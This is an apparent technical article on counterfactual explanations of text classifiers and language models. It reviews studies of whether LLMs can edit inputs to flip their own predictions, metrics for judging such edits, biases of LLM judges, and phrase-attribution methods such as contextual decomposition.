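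Another failure is more informative about the classifier. The first sentence describes a girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, and the second is "The girl is outside". To get from neutral to contradiction, the language model moves her indoors, which any reader would accept as a contradiction. The classifier still predicts neutral. In the fourth round, when she is "indoors riding a pink scooter", it switches to entailment. This isn't the edit the user asked for, but it is good evidence that the classifier mishandles indoors and outdoors. Wang and colleagues' flip rates count any change of label, so this case would count as a success even though it never reached the contrast label.

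The loop suits a classifier that a team can query repeatedly. LLaMA 3.3 70B needed almost no revision on film reviews but nearly three rounds on average for the first sentences of SNLI pairs. A written critique adds another call to the language model in each round. A reader should also know how many attempts came before the edit shown, because the twentieth rewrite of a sentence may flip the label for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

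### Predict, edit, classify again

When a model explains its own prediction, the same weights produce both the prediction and the edit. In principle, the model could use whatever produced its answer to work out what would change that answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) presents a test of whether models do this, and later studies have built on it.

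In one example, Llama 2 70B reads a CV and answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate is a good fit for a senior software job. After a "no", the user asks for an edit of at most five words that would make the answer "yes". The model changes a bachelor's degree in biology to one in computer science. The user then opens a new conversation, pastes in the edited CV and asks the original question again. The model answers "yes", so the edit passes.

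The test needs no probabilities or gradients, so it works with a commercial model that returns only text. Madsen and colleagues ran it on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, answering two sets of multiple-choice questions about short texts, and judging whether one text follows from another. They counted only inputs the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass the test without changing a word when asked to make the review negative.

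Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon did poorly throughout. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but two limits of the method still apply. A model that fails might still produce a correct edit if prompted differently. Passing also doesn't prove that a model has self-knowledge, because a model that both classifies and edits reviews much as people do will pass without it. Consistent with this, it made little difference whether Madsen and colleagues asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text.

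### A sum that should come to 25

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, applied the test to seven newer models and a wider range of tasks. One of their examples is a school maths problem: a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans are added, and adding gummy worms doubles the total to 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B gets this right. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changes the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answers 26 when given it in a new conversation.

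Changing a single number would work. If the box starts at 3.5 pounds, its weight goes to 10.5, then 12.5, then 25. To find this edit, the model would have to work backwards from the answer, which is harder than replacing an adjective.

The results follow the same pattern. For the four larger models, which have 24 to 70 billion parameters, 92% to 99% of edits to single sentences from film reviews produced the requested label. The share was 84% to 90% for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan, 34% to 100% for predictions of people's income from census descriptions, and 0% to 13% for maths problems.

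Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tested the models with the earlier conversation still in their context. On the maths problems, the success rate of Mistral Small 24B rose from 0% to 86%, and that of Gemma 2 27B from 6% to 85%. The edited problems were the same, but the models could now repeat the requested answer from the conversation. A chatbot asked to check its own edit in the same chat can therefore pass the test by copying. But on the loan-type decisions, including the conversation lowered Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 90% to 77%.

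They also tried the two-step prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B on those decisions, the average successful edit shrank from 30% of the text to 11%, but the success rate fell from 90% to 47%. For Gemma 2 27B on sentence pairs, the edits also became much smaller, and the success rate rose from 23% to 72%.

In the paper's results for direct prompts, the larger model of a family does better than the smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. The paper's statement that smaller models tend to succeed more often therefore needs correcting.

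### Too far, or not far enough

None of these studies could establish whether a successful edit was larger than necessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit to a free text that would flip the model's prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using rows of a table instead of free text. They put each row into a fixed template of sentences such as "The number of bedrooms is: 3".

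Mayne and colleagues used three tables. In the first, the model uses a person's age and education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. In the second, it uses a house's area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it costs more than $1.5 million. In the third, it uses a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict heart disease. Each table contains every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 rows. They collected the model's prediction for every row so they could look up the nearest row with the other label.

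They measured distance as the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Here z and z′ are two rows, p is the number of features, and zₖ is the value of feature k. The *excess distance* of an edit is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest row that flips the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts that a house of 3,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors is worth less than $1.5 million, and would switch its prediction if the area alone rose to 5,000. Areas range from 500 to 10,000, so the smallest edit has a distance of (2,000/9,500)/4, or 0.05. If the model instead proposes 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.59. The prediction flips, but the edit doesn't show that an extra 2,000 square feet would have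 been enough. OpenAI's o3 proposed exactly these maximum values 46% of the time when it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They asked each model for an edit of any size and, separately, for the smallest edit that would just cross the model's decision boundary. The prompt for the smallest edit explained the distance measure. The table gives averages over the seven models, and excess distance is calculated only for edits that flipped the prediction.

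| Data | Any edit: flip rate | Excess distance | Smallest edit: flip rate | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

Edits made without a limit nearly always change the prediction, but they are much larger than necessary. When there is a limit, most edits are too small to change it. The few that succeed are close to the minimum, but often only because the original row was already near the decision boundary. No model found the smallest edit for more than 32% of the rows in any table, even when asked for it.

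Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Given four rows of data, o3 picked the one closest to a fifth row in all 1,000 trials, and the two DeepSeek models were right in more than 98%. An unstable decision boundary doesn't explain the failures either. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

They suspect that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 written reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often referred to the boundary of some other model that it could not inspect. They then gave it a six-step plan that required it to imagine seeing each candidate edit afresh and predict its own answer. On house prices, this raised the flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a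 model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. This explanation is reasonable, but a written trace may leave out much of what the model computes, and they did not measure the accuracy of the predictions in detail.

### Larger models flip more often

The most recent of these studies, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas and colleagues, September 2026), returns to ordinary text. It tested four LLaMA-3 models and six Qwen-2.5 models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on sentence pairs labelled as entailment or not. All the prompts asked for minimal changes, and the model always classified the edited text separately.

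Flip rates rose steeply with model size (rank correlation 0.87). In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, each doubling of size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The table shows flip rates for a direct prompt, then for the two-step prompt.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3%, 4% | 22%, 11% |
| LLaMA 3B | 44%, 46% | 21%, 25% |
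| LLaMA 8B | 80%, 94% | 65%, 64% |
| LLaMA 70B | 82%, 89% | 87%, 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17%, 12% | 53%, 55% |
| Qwen 3B | 22%, 29% | 55%, 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 65%, 81% | 80%, 85% |
| Qwen 14B | 81%, 74% | 84%, 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92%, 82% | 95%, 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 94%, 83% | 94%, 92% |

The 12 points are an average, and the gains shrink as the models get larger. On film reviews with a direct prompt, LLaMA gained 77 points over the three doublings from 1B to 8B, but less than three points over the slightly more than three doublings from 8B to 70B. The average is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a still larger model would do. Results for the smallest models are also hard to interpret, because a very small model that gives nearly every review the same label would show a low flip rate however good its edits were.

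Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed the words that people consider decisive. Both datasets come with passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the label. Their measure, Evidence-Supported Modification Precision (ESMP), is the share of changes that fall inside those passages:

ESMP = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements inside the marked passages, and FP is the number outside them. In the dull movie example, suppose the annotators marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage". The direct edit changes all five words and also removes "the audience", so its ESMP is 5/7, or 0.71. The two-step edit changes only "dull", "predictable" and "failed", so its ESMP is 1.

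Real edits did worse. The highest average for any model and prompt was 0.61, so even there about two changes in five fell outside the human evidence. ESMP also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78, and Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and only the flip rate in their evidence concerns the model's behaviour. A model that relied on something odd, such as the length of a review, could still score well on ESMP by editing the adjectives.

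The two-step prompt gave the highest ESMP in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits closest to the original text also in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it made the edits less faithful. Its average flip rate of 63% was lower than the 65% for a third prompt, which kept the model's original prediction in the conversation while it wrote the edit, but about the same as the 62% for the direct prompt. The loss is concentrated in the Qwen models from 14B upwards, where the average fell from 90% to 84%. For those models, naming the words first produced edits that look better to a person but flip the prediction slightly less often. One possible reason is that the prompt confines the model to the words it has listed, and the list is incomplete.

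### Close to the original or close to the boundary

The last two studies appear to disagree. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes, their largest models still flipped more than 80% of their predictions. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, models flipped between 20% and 36% on average, and there was no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task.

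Part of the difference comes from the inputs. A model can reverse the sentiment of a review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which takes the text well past the point where the label changes. A row of numbers has no such word to replace, so the model has to work out where its own prediction changes, for example at 4,500 square feet or at 6,000. The second study's prompt also required an edit that only just crosses the boundary, whereas the first study used "minimal" more loosely.

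The two studies also measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text an edit preserves, and they state that preserving most of it does not make an edit the smallest possible. In a 300-word review, for example, the model might replace five adjectives when replacing one would have flipped the label. The edit would change less than 2% of the words, and its ESMP would be perfect if annotators had marked all five adjectives. But four of the changes would be unnecessary, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the prediction depended on all five. The high flip rates on film reviews may therefore hide the same overshoot found in the tables.

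The open models in the study by Mayne and colleagues all had at least 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the other study came below that size. The two results are therefore compatible. A model needs a certain size to flip its own predictions reliably, but increasing its size further has not been shown to help it find its decision boundary.

Kalyvas and colleagues used two open model families from 2024, and none of the models was trained to reason at length before answering. The LLaMA models differ in version as well as size, since the two smaller ones are version 3.2 and the two larger ones are version 3.1. The newest model in any of the self-explanation studies covered here is o3, from April 2025, so these studies cannot establish how well today's leading models explain themselves.

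The tasks are also narrow. In film reviews, people would mostly change the words that decide the label, so a model can succeed by imitating people. A harder test would use a predictor with a known quirk, such as relying on the star rating, and check whether the edits reveal it. Neither study used free text for which the smallest edit was known.

For someone who needs an explanation now, these results favour asking the model for several edits of different sizes, testing each in a new conversation, and keeping the smallest that flips the label. The model then only has to propose candidates, and the choice between them depends on how it actually labels each one.

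## Testing an edit before relying on it

An edit can change the prediction and still mislead the reader. Most of its changes may have had no effect, or the new text may be so odd that the model's prediction for it means little. Researchers usually report a flip rate, an edit size and a fluency ratio, but these measure a method's average performance, and judging a single edit requires further checks.

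### Did the label change?

For N inputs, the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

The bracket is 1 when the predictor f gives the edited text x′ᵢ the contrast label y′ᵢ, and 0 otherwise. A single edit can be checked by running the predictor on the edited text. This catches edits that sound like good reasons but leave the prediction unchanged.

The formula varies between papers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* counts any change of label, which is equivalent when there are only two labels. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist*, compare the edited text's label with the true label of the original. Their formula counts a flip when a classifier mistakes a positive review for a negative one, even if the editor returns the review unchanged. They want to make new training data, for which the true label matters. To explain a prediction,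 one should compare the predictor's outputs for the original and edited texts.

An edit also counts as a flip whether the contrast label gets 51% or 99%. At 51%, a trivial rewording might undo it. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2022) therefore lets the user set a threshold that the probability of the contrast label must exceed. A higher threshold makes the flip more secure, but the smallest edit that meets it will be the same size or larger.

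### How much of the text changed?

edit size = Levenshtein(x, x′) / (number of words in x)

In one of Gilo and Markovitch's examples, "best punjabi food i've had in the north american continent" becomes negative when "worst" replaces "best". This changes one of the ten words, so the edit size is 0.1.

Ross and colleagues describe this measure as running from 0 to 1, but insertions can push it higher. The ballerina description that grew from 22 words to 74 needed at least 52 insertions, so its edit size is at least 2.36. *An Empirical Study* divides by the length of the longer text instead, which would give the same edit a size of at least 0.70. Sizes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

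Average edit size can also mislead, because a method that succeeds only on easy texts seems to need small edits if the average leaves out its failures. Gilo and Markovitch address this by giving every method the same fallback, the closest training text that has the contrast label.

Edit size shows when a text has been rewritten wholesale, but it weights all words equally, so inserting "not" counts the same as inserting "very". It also measures only closeness in wording, and a text that shares most of its words with the original can be further from it in meaning than a paraphrase that shares fewer.

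### Does the new text still read naturally?

The fluency ratio divides a language model's loss on the edited text by its loss on the original:

L(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the rest of x)

fluency = L(x′) / L(x)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the language model's probability for token xᵢ given all the others. The check catches broken grammar and random words.

A check on the loss ratio can miss a single bad word in a long text. Suppose the loss averages 2 per token and the editor replaces one token with an absurd one whose loss is 12. If the other losses stay the same, the total for a 230-token review rises from 460 to 470, a ratio of 1.02. In a ten-token sentence, it rises from 20 to 30, a ratio of 1.5. Gilo and Markovitch reject a text only if its ratio is above 1.5, so both edits would pass.

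Three raters also scored each of 50 film review sentences and their edited versions from 1 (not a film review) to 5 (a film review). The originals averaged 3.66 and the edits 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 50 pairs, the test could have missed a real difference. A clumsy edit could also score well, because the scale measures only whether a sentence is a film review.

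Improving one of the three measures can worsen the others. *CREST* (2023) reports that aiming directly for small edits can make them less fluent and less likely to change the label. *CEval* (2024), a benchmark for edited texts, found no method that did well on everything. Methods with good flip rates and edit sizes often wrote worse text, while language models with simple prompts wrote better text but did worse on flip rate and edit size.

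### Undoing what wasn't needed

A "minimal" edit is rarely the smallest possible, because the program that made it tried only some of the possible texts. Gilo and Markovitch's search, for example, replaces, inserts or deletes words, and chooses which text to develop next by weighing its distance from the original against how close the predictor is to giving the contrast label. It first looks for any edit that flips the prediction, then puts more weight on distance in later passes.

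On short film reviews, with the predictor from the MiCE experiments, Gilo and Markovitch's search reached an average edit size of 0.207, against 0.256 for MiCE, so MiCE must have missed smaller edits for at least some of those texts. But on Yelp reviews MiCE averaged 0.266 and the search 0.56, even though the search had a budget of 2,000 calls to its language models and MiCE needed roughly 1,080 model calls. Neither program, then, reliably finds the minimum. When Gilo and Markovitch set the search to minimise the difference in meaning instead, it did better than MiCE on Yelp as well, so which edit counts as small also depends on the choice of distance.

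Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of a MiCE edit might flip the label without the rest. A user can remove the unneeded changes by restoring the original wording of one change at a time and rerunning the predictor. If it still gives the contrast label, the user keeps the original wording there and tests the next change. When no single change can be undone without losing the contrast label, the user tries pairs and then larger groups.

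A made-up example shows why the groups are necessary. A predictor labels "The film is gripping but the ending is terrible" negative. An editor inserts "not", replaces "gripping" with "boring" and replaces "terrible" with "fine". The predictor labels the result, "The film is not boring but the ending is fine", positive. In the table, a score above 0 means positive.

| What is undone | Resulting text | Score | Label |
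|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The film is not boring but the ending is fine | +2 | positive |
| "fine" | The film is not boring but the ending is terrible | −2 | negative |
| "not" | The film is boring but the ending is fine | −1 | negative |
| "boring" | The film is not gripping but the ending is fine | −1 | negative |
| "not" and "boring" | The film is gripping but the ending is fine | +3 | positive |

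If any one of the three changes is undone, the label no longer flips, so checking them one at a time would make all three seem necessary. But the label still flips when "not" and "boring" are undone together. This reduces the edit from three changes in nine words (0.33) to one (0.11) and changes the explanation to say that the ending alone decided the label.

Checking the editor's changes one at a time is enough if adding more of them never moves the prediction back towards the original label. Negation can violate this condition, because "not" and "boring" each make the text more negative alone but cancel out together. Treating neighbouring changes as one unit would have solved this case, but not one where the two words were far apart.

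Checking every group of changes is feasible only for short edits. An edit with 40 changes, about the average for a film review edited by MiCE, contains 780 pairs but more than a trillion subsets. Checking single changes, pairs and whole phrases is a reasonable compromise, since each check needs only the predictor's label, not new text from an editor.

Pruning can leave partly restored sentences ungrammatical, so the result needs another fluency check. If the editor added both "superb" and "excellent" where either would do, pruning keeps whichever it tests last. Even an edit with no superfluous part may not be the smallest, because a replacement the editor never proposed might work with fewer changes.

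### Editing the edit back

The smallest edit that changes an ordinary review's label is unknown, but Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found an indirect way to measure how far an editor is from it. They run the editor again on the edited text to change the label back. Restoring the original text would do this, so if the second edit makes more changes than the first, the editor has failed to find a smaller edit that exists.

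Their measure, inconsistency, is the number of extra words:

inc(x) = max(0, d(e(e(x)), e(x)) − d(e(x), x))

Here e(x) is the editor's output for text x, and d is the Levenshtein distance in words, not divided by length. If the first edit changes five words and the return edit changes twelve, the inconsistency is 7. If the return edit changes three, it is 0. A positive value means that a smaller return edit existed, but a value of 0 doesn't show that either edit was minimal, because both could have changed more words than necessary.

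Filandrianos and colleagues tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, a program that attacks classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. They used 500 film reviews and the Newsgroups test set, with the predictors from the MiCE experiments. The table gives the average inconsistency after one return trip and how often the first edit changed a text's label.

| Editor | Film reviews: extra words | First flip rate | Newsgroups: extra words | First flip rate |
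|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 100% | 11.11 | 87% |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 87% | 0.99 | 77% |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 62% | 0.04 | 79% |

On film reviews, MiCE looks nearly perfect when it first edits a review back to its original label, but not when it has to flip the prediction away from that label again. The averages over one and two steps imply that the second step alone takes about 11 extra words. Filandrianos and colleagues found the same alternation at later steps and suggest that praise left in an edited review makes it easy to push the prediction back to positive. The first return edit is then short even when the original edit was larger than necessary, so the 0.86 is weak evidence that MiCE's edits are small.

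The Newsgroups figure may make MiCE look worse than it is. MiCE aims for the predictor's second most probable label, and after the first edit that label isn't necessarily the original one. When it is a third topic, the original text is no longer a valid answer, so a longer edit doesn't show that MiCE changed more than it needed to. Filandrianos and colleagues also think having to reach a specific label probably explains the high value.

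On film reviews, 83% of Polyjuice's edits in the first two steps erased more than 70% of the text. TextFooler's score is near zero because it consistently chooses from a fixed list of close synonyms, so the score doesn't show that it explains predictions well. It also left the label unchanged for 38% of the reviews.

Repeated editing also tests flip rate and fluency. After nine rounds, MiCE's flip rate on film reviews had fallen from 100% to 86%, so the initial 100% depended partly on the texts in the test set. Its edits also became about 5% harder for the general version of GPT-2 to predict but 12% easier for a version trained on film reviews, so whether a fluency score improves or worsens can depend on which language model computes it.

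### Different words, same flip

Small edits of the same text don't have to resemble each other. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits of film reviews with edits people had made to reverse the reviews' true sentiment. They used the 76 reviews for which the human edit also changed the predictor's label.

Human edits averaged 0.149 in size and MiCE edits 0.179, yet MiCE changed on average only 29.8% of the original words that people changed. An editor that picked 17.9% of the words at random would, on average, change about 18% of the words people changed, so the agreement is only a little better than chance.

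Both edits flip the predictor's label on all 76 reviews, so at least two quite different changes can usually flip the label of the same text. Each edit shows that its changes are enough to switch the label, but not that the words it left alone didn't matter. A reader who sees only the MiCE edit could wrongly conclude that the predictor ignores the adjectives a person would have changed.

The low overlap doesn't show that MiCE chose poor edits, either. People had to make a positive review truly negative, while MiCE only had to make the predictor label it negative. If the predictor depends on the rating at the end, MiCE can just change the rating, but a person would have to rewrite the praise. The overlap also doesn't show that the predictor reasons differently from people, because the human edits in all 76 reviews changed its label too. Reviews where the human edit failed to change the label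 were left out, and those are the most likely to reveal such a difference.

### Explanation, attack or new meaning

An edit can change the predictor's label, the true label, both, or neither. The examples come from edits described earlier.

| | True label changes | True label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's label changes | "terrible" becomes "great" | An admiring review's rating drops from 7/10 to 4/10 |
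| Predictor's label stays the same | The girl outside on a scooter moves indoors, and the pair stays "neutral" | "file" becomes a synonym with no effect |

An explanatory edit can be anywhere in the top row, but an adversarial example has to be in the top right cell, and its new prediction must be wrong. Gilo and Markovitch add that an explanation needs readable text, whereas an attack doesn't.

The same edit can be both an attack and an explanation. The review with the lowered rating is still full of praise, so the negative prediction is a mistake that an attacker could exploit. The edit is also a good explanation, because it shows that the rating outweighed everything else in the review. Most attack programs are unsuitable as explainers because they only make changes that preserve meaning. They would never replace "love" with "hate", even where that edit would most directly explain why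 a review is positive.

The top right cell also includes edits that correct a wrong prediction. In a reading question from Ross and colleagues, Mark goes up once in George's plane and jokingly thanks him for "those two trips". The predictor answers that he went up twice. When MiCE changes "trips" to "tricks", along with a few nearby words, the predictor switches to the right answer, "only once". The true label stays the same because Mark still flew once, but the edit corrects an error instead of causing one, as an attack would.

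Someone who reads the edited text can usually tell which column the edit belongs in. An edit in the left column shows that the predictor can respond to a change in meaning, at least in this case. An edit in the right column is stronger evidence that either the original prediction or the new one is wrong.

### Asking a language model to judge

Running the predictor on the edited text shows whether the predicted label changed, so this check doesn't need a judge. A judge is useful for determining the edited text's true label and assessing the quality of its writing, and researchers increasingly use language models for both.

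Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with 90 native English speakers. Five language models edited news articles, film review sentences and pairs of sentences, using two kinds of prompt. People saw 45 edits for each combination and chose the label that fitted best. The table covers the edits that Qwen2.5 7B wrote with a two-step prompt, and gives the share that changed the true label according to people and to three of the judge models.

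| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, the editor itself | 60% | 86% | 56% |
| Phi-4 14B, an unrelated model | 61% | 86% | 65% |
| BERT, trained on each dataset | 35% | 85% | 66% |

The paper describes its differences as judge minus people, but the table converts them as people minus judge because the numbers add up only that way. The judges missed many changes in news topics and sentence pairs, and reported changes in film reviews that people didn't. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

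Unrelated models that were not trained on the dataset most often gave the result closest to people's. They gave the closest result 2.17 times as often as the furthest one, while the ratio for classifiers trained on the dataset was 0.54. These classifiers were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts, so accuracy on such texts is a poor guide for choosing a judge. An edited text may contain evidence for both labels, which ordinary examples seldom do.

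The human figures are also somewhat doubtful. People judged that 100% of the sentence-pair edits had changed the label, for all five editors and both prompts, although their agreement with each other was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) found instead that sentence pairs were the harder task, and that language models often failed to change their labels. The judges also rated larger sets than people did. With 45 edits, chance could move a human figure of 62% by about 14 points in either direction, so the average gap is partly noise. But matching totals can hide disagreement, because a judge and a person may accept the same number of edits but not the same ones.

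Nguyen and colleagues tested a different weakness by giving language-model judges edits with deliberately wrong labels. The judges strongly tended to agree with whatever label they were given. GPT-4 did this less, and its scores followed the automatic measures well. An early version of *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* called GPT-4 a reliable evaluator on this basis, but the published version adds that it strongly preferred its own edits.

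More encouragingly, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) found that language models could predict human ratings of such explanations with high accuracy. But predicting how people will rate an explanation is a different task from deciding which label the edited text deserves. Wang and colleagues tested only open models, none released after early 2025, so newer models may agree more closely with people.

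Because of these biases, the judge should come from a different model family than the editor. It should see the edited text and the list of possible labels, but not be told which label is the original or which is the intended contrast label, so that it can't simply copy the answer from the prompt. A person should still read the edits on which the judge and the predictor disagree, since those are most likely to expose a fault in either.

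## Scoring a phrase

Rerunning the predictor shows whether an edit works, but phrase scores have no equally simple check. Three sensible methods can give the same word three different scores, some positive and some negative, and all can be right because they measure different things.

### Three scores for "good"

An invented sentiment classifier gives the text "not good" one score for "negative" and another for "positive". The margin for "negative" is the first score minus the second, so a margin above zero favours "negative". The margin is 0 with both words blanked out, 0.5 with only "not" visible, −2 with only "good" visible, and 2 with both visible.

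| Method | Calculation | Score for "good" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 − 0.5 | +1.5 | What does "good" add when "not" is already there? |
| Shapley value | (1.5 − 2) / 2 | −0.25 | What is its share of the total margin of 2? |
| Word shown alone | −2 − 0 | −2 | How does the predictor treat "good" without other words? |

The +1.5 is the score to use for predicting what would happen if the writer deleted "good", and the −2 is the one for checking whether the classifier has learned that "good" is praise. Using the +1.5 for that check would lead to the wrong conclusion. The Shapley value suits neither purpose, because two large effects with opposite signs nearly cancel and make "good" look almost irrelevant.

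The interaction between the words is 2 − 0.5 − (−2) + 0 = 3.5, which is also the difference between +1.5 and −2. Occlusion includes the whole interaction in the score of "good", the Shapley value includes half of it, and showing the word alone includes none of it.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove words, which output they measure, and how they summarise the results. The three scores for "good" differ only in the third choice. Occlusion and showing the word alone each use a single comparison. The Shapley value uses every comparison, but a reader can't recover the 3.5 from it.

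One remedy is to score groups of words as well as single words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value to groups. With groups of up to two words, the index gives "not" 0.5, "good" −2 and the pair 3.5, which add up to the full margin of 2. These three scores describe the invented classifier completely. But a sentence of twenty words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which are too many to read.

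A phrase score avoids this by treating neighbouring words as a single unit. Blanking out "not good" lowers the margin from 2 to 0, so the phrase scores 2. Adding the occlusion scores of the two words would give 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, which counts their interaction twice.

### Following a phrase through the network

Occlusion only needs the predictor's output. *Contextual decomposition* instead follows the phrase through the network's calculations. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, which update two lists of numbers after each word:

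c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here c_t is the network's memory after word t, and h_t is the hidden state the network computes from that memory. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content g_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. After the last word, a final layer turns the hidden state into a score for each label.

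Contextual decomposition splits each hidden state in two:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

The part β_t comes from the phrase alone. The part γ_t contains everything that involves other words, including their joint effects with the phrase. The memory is split in the same way. Both parts start at zero, and the method updates them with a rule for each kind of operation.

**Linear layers.** A linear layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant, the bias. Multiplication distributes over addition, so Wh = Wβ + Wγ. The current word's contribution goes to the phrase part if the word belongs to the phrase, and to the rest otherwise. The method keeps the bias separate for now and calls it ζ.

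**Activations.** Functions such as tanh don't split so neatly, because tanh(β + γ) differs from tanh(β) + tanh(γ). The method therefore averages the effect of the phrase part without the rest and with it. If there is no bias, the new phrase part is

β′ = ½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

This is the Shapley value again, with the two parts as the players. A gate can have up to four parts: the current word, the bias, and the two halves of the previous state. The method averages over the orders in which these parts could be added, but Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first.

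**Products.** When the LSTM multiplies two lists a and b, each already split, the phrase keeps only the products that involve no other words:

β = β_a ⊙ β_b + β_a ⊙ ζ_b + ζ_a ⊙ β_b

Suppose a gate has the value 0.5, with 0.2 from the phrase and 0.3 from the rest. It multiplies new content of −0.4, with 0.5 from the phrase and −0.9 from the rest. The product is −0.2. The phrase's share is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the remaining −0.3 goes to the rest, including −0.03 from products that mix the phrase with other words.

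The method repeats these steps for every word, including those after the phrase, because the memory still holds part of the phrase's contribution. The final layer then turns β_T into the phrase's score and γ_T into a score for everything else. The two scores add up to the hidden state's full contribution to the output.

The parts add up to the exact total, but the split between them can still be wrong. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that words interact nonlinearly, so the phrase part only approximates the phrase's effect. Another source of error is how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words.

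### "Used to be my favorite"

Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with four older methods on LSTMs that classified the sentiment of film and Yelp reviews. One Yelp review contains the phrase "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is strongly positive. The older methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

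A longer example begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney", praises her looks and acting, and then complains about her choice of roles. The LSTM predicted negative sentiment, and only contextual decomposition marked the first half as positive. For a wider test, the team collected reviews in which a passage of one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative passages, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, a simple gradient method 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients also gave 87% of the positive passages negative scores.

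The method also measures negation directly. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtracted the scores of the negating word and of the words it negates. The remainder is the interaction between the two parts. These interaction scores clearly separated phrases that negation makes negative from those it makes positive, such as "isn't a bad film". Occlusion could produce the same kind of score, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

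All these tests have the weakness of taking the right answer from people's labels or a simpler classifier. This assumes that the LSTM treats "favorite" as praise because readers do. A program that looked up each phrase in a sentiment dictionary would do very well on the tests without using the LSTM. The results are therefore good evidence that the scores are plausible, but weaker evidence that they are faithful.

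### One phrase, two scores

The activation rule lets other words back into the phrase's score. Take one tanh unit with no bias, and suppose the phrase contributes 1 to its input. If the rest contributes 0, the phrase part after the activation is tanh(1), or 0.76. If the rest contributes 2, the rule gives

½ [tanh(1) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(3) − tanh(2)] = ½ × 0.762 + ½ × 0.031 ≈ 0.40

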